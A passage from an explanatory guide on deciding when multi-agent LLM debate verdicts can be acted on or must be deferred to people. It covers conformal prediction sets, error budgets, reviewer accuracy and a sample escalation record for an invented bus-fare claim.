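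*From Debate to Decision* used half of its questions to set the thresholds and the other half, 4,158 questions, to measure the results. The models agreed unanimously on 4,020 of these and were right on 3,434 and wrong on 586. The prediction sets held more than one answer for 81.9% of the wrong cases and 31.9% of the right ones. Deferring every case with more than one answer in its set leaves about 106 wrong answers and 2,339 right ones. The table compares this with simpler rules, including two thresholds tuned on the calibration questions, one for the top probability and one for entropy (how spread out the probability is over the answers).

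| Rule | Wrong answers deferred | Right answers deferred | Answers left to act on | Right among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act on every unanimous answer | 0% | 0% | 4,020 | 85.4% |
| Prediction set | 81.9% | 31.9% | 2,445 | 95.7% |
| Top probability of at least 95% | 79.4% | 26.8% | 2,634 | 95.4% |
| Tuned probability threshold | 79.7% | 33.5% | 2,403 | 95.0% |
| Tuned entropy threshold | 80.0% | 35.1% | 2,346 | 95.0% |

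A plain 95% threshold needs no calibration and did almost as well as the prediction sets. It acted on about 190 more answers and made about 15 more errors. The main reasons to use prediction sets are therefore the guarantee and the list of candidates they give the reviewer.

These figures describe decisions made after the last round. A system that stops early might already have acted on some of the wrong answers. The results also varied widely between subjects, which the averages don't show. In mathematics, where the models were very confident, the sets flagged only 4 of 35 wrong answers. In law, they flagged 97.5% of the wrong answers but also 95.9% of the right ones. The average set in law held 6.9 of the 10 options, which is little help to a reviewer.

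Demanding more certainty can make the sets too large to be useful. With a 99% target, the average set in law grew to 9.2 options by the last round. Debate had made the models more confident in their mistakes, so they gave some right answers a probability close to zero, and the threshold had to fall far enough to include those answers.

### Setting an error budget

*Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) estimates reliability from past debates that resemble the current one, whereas conformal prediction uses one threshold for all cases of a given kind. Its guarantee accounts for early stopping. The user first sets an error budget, the largest acceptable share of cases in which the system acts on a wrong answer. After each round, the system finds past debates in which the leading answer had a similar probability and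 a similar lead over the runner-up, and calculates how often that answer was right. It then subtracts an allowance for the differences between the debates and another for the limited number of them. If the result is high enough, the system acts. Otherwise the debate continues, and after four rounds the case goes to a person.

With 512 similar debates, the allowance for limited numbers is 7.7 percentage points, so even a perfect record supports an estimate of at most 92.3%. With 60 debates, the same formula gives at most 78%.

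The method worked well on the larger question sets. On MMLU-Pro, a set of professional exam questions, it acted on 71% and was right on 94% of those. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning problems, it acted on 84% and was right on 96% of those. On MuSR, which has only 756 questions, it acted in just two of ten random splits of the data.

Wang and colleagues emphasise that the method used only 9 to 12% of its error budget on the four sets where it had enough data. But the budgets were very loose, and the one for MMLU-Pro allowed wrong actions on 38% of questions, although acting on every final answer would have been wrong on only about 16%. The measured accuracy is therefore more informative than the guarantee, which also depends on assumptions about how similar the past debates are to new ones. Simple thresholds, tuned to act on the same share of questions, came within 1.6 points of the method's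 accuracy. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and see the main benefit as a declared limit and explicit assumptions that people can examine before deployment.

*When Should an AI Workflow Release?* (2026) takes a related approach to systems that repeatedly generate and check an answer. The approach limits the chance that such a system releases an answer to a task it can't solve reliably.

### If reviewers are slow or wrong

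Escalating a claim to people takes time, and people make mistakes too. The human judges who read debates on scientific topics were right only about 59% of the time. Few published designs leave the decision to a person. In Motger and colleagues' survey, these belong to a residual group that makes up less than 5% of designs.

Based on the figures in *From Debate to Decision*, the prediction sets would send human reviewers about 1,575 unanimous answers, of which 480 are wrong and 1,095 are right. Reviewers who judge 80% of each group correctly would stop 384 wrong answers and block 219 right ones. At 60% accuracy, they would stop 288 and block 438. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, review is worthwhile only if the reviewers are right more than about 70% of the time.

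So escalation should give the officer the unresolved point and a way to investigate it, such as access to the ticket sales or an analyst who knows the subject. The officer shouldn't be asked to pick a winner from the transcript. New evidence can make the officer more accurate than the people in those experiments, who mostly had only the arguments. If no new evidence is available, the officer should be able to leave the claim unverified.

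A delay also does less harm if the council doesn't have to hold back the whole report. It can publish the part of a claim that exact checks support and leave out the rest. Officers can deal first with the claims that affect a decision, such as setting next year's fares.

Liu and colleagues use a faster form of escalation, in which new model instances answer an unresolved question without seeing the debate. The debaters' arguments can't influence these instances, but the instances may share the same misconceptions. Their answers are useful as further advice but shouldn't replace the person.

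### When a calibrated verdict could bind

For some low-stakes claims, the cost of human review is greater than the harm from an occasional error. Suppose the council receives thousands of passenger comments a year, a model sorts them into five topics, and debates decide the borderline cases. A comment in the wrong topic does little damage, and an officer can move it later. A verdict could reasonably bind here under these conditions:

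- **The cases recur.** The council has settled examples that resemble the new ones, and it checks each type of comment separately.
- **The record is long enough.** An officer checks at least 60 verdicts that the rule would have accepted and finds no errors. If the true error rate were 5% or more, a clean record of 60 would occur less than 5% of the time. If the officer finds one error, the same standard requires 93 verdicts.
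- **The procedure stays fixed.** The council chooses the models, instructions, threshold and number of attempts before the test, and repeats the test if any of them changes.
- **Mistakes are easy to find and reverse.** An officer keeps checking a random sample. If errors exceed the limit, verdicts become advisory again.

Even then, the record should read "accepted automatically under a 5% error limit", not "verified". Claim (d) doesn't qualify because the council has no series of similar causal claims with known answers, and because next year's fares may depend on the claim.

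### A record for claim (d)

The record has to show someone who wasn't there what the debate left unresolved and what to do about it. The entries below are invented, like the rest of the bus example.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | "The fare cut caused most of the rise in passengers." The wording stayed the same throughout the debate. |
| Reason for the debate | No exact test settles the claim, and the model reviewer was uncertain. |
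| Proposer's position | True. The rise began in May, before the college opened, and 4,000 of the 6,000 extra daily trips were on other routes. |
| Critic's position | Not shown. Nobody has estimated how many of these passengers would have travelled at the old fare. |
| Evidence | The operator's monthly counts for each route, and the public record of the college's opening. All the passenger figures come from the operator, so they count as one source. |
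| Unresolved point | How much passenger numbers would have grown without the fare cut. |
| Verdict | Undecided. The judge found for the proposer when the proposer's speech came first, and for neither side when the order was reversed. |
| Status | Unverified. |
| Next action | The council's transport analyst approves a comparison city by 15 March, then requests its passenger counts for the same months. Growth below about 3% supports the claim, and growth above about 7% refutes it. Anything in between requires student travel figures as well. |
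| Wording until then | "Passenger numbers rose after the fare cut." |
| Attached files | Both transcripts, the models' names and versions, and their instructions. |

The temporary wording is safe even though the council hasn't settled claim (c), because the rise began in May, after both possible dates for the cut. The next action has a named person and a deadline, because otherwise an escalated claim can sit in a queue until someone publishes it by mistake.

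When the comparison figures arrive, the analyst should add the result to the record and leave the original verdict in place. If officers do this for every debated claim, the council will build up the settled cases it needs to measure how often its debates reach the right verdict.
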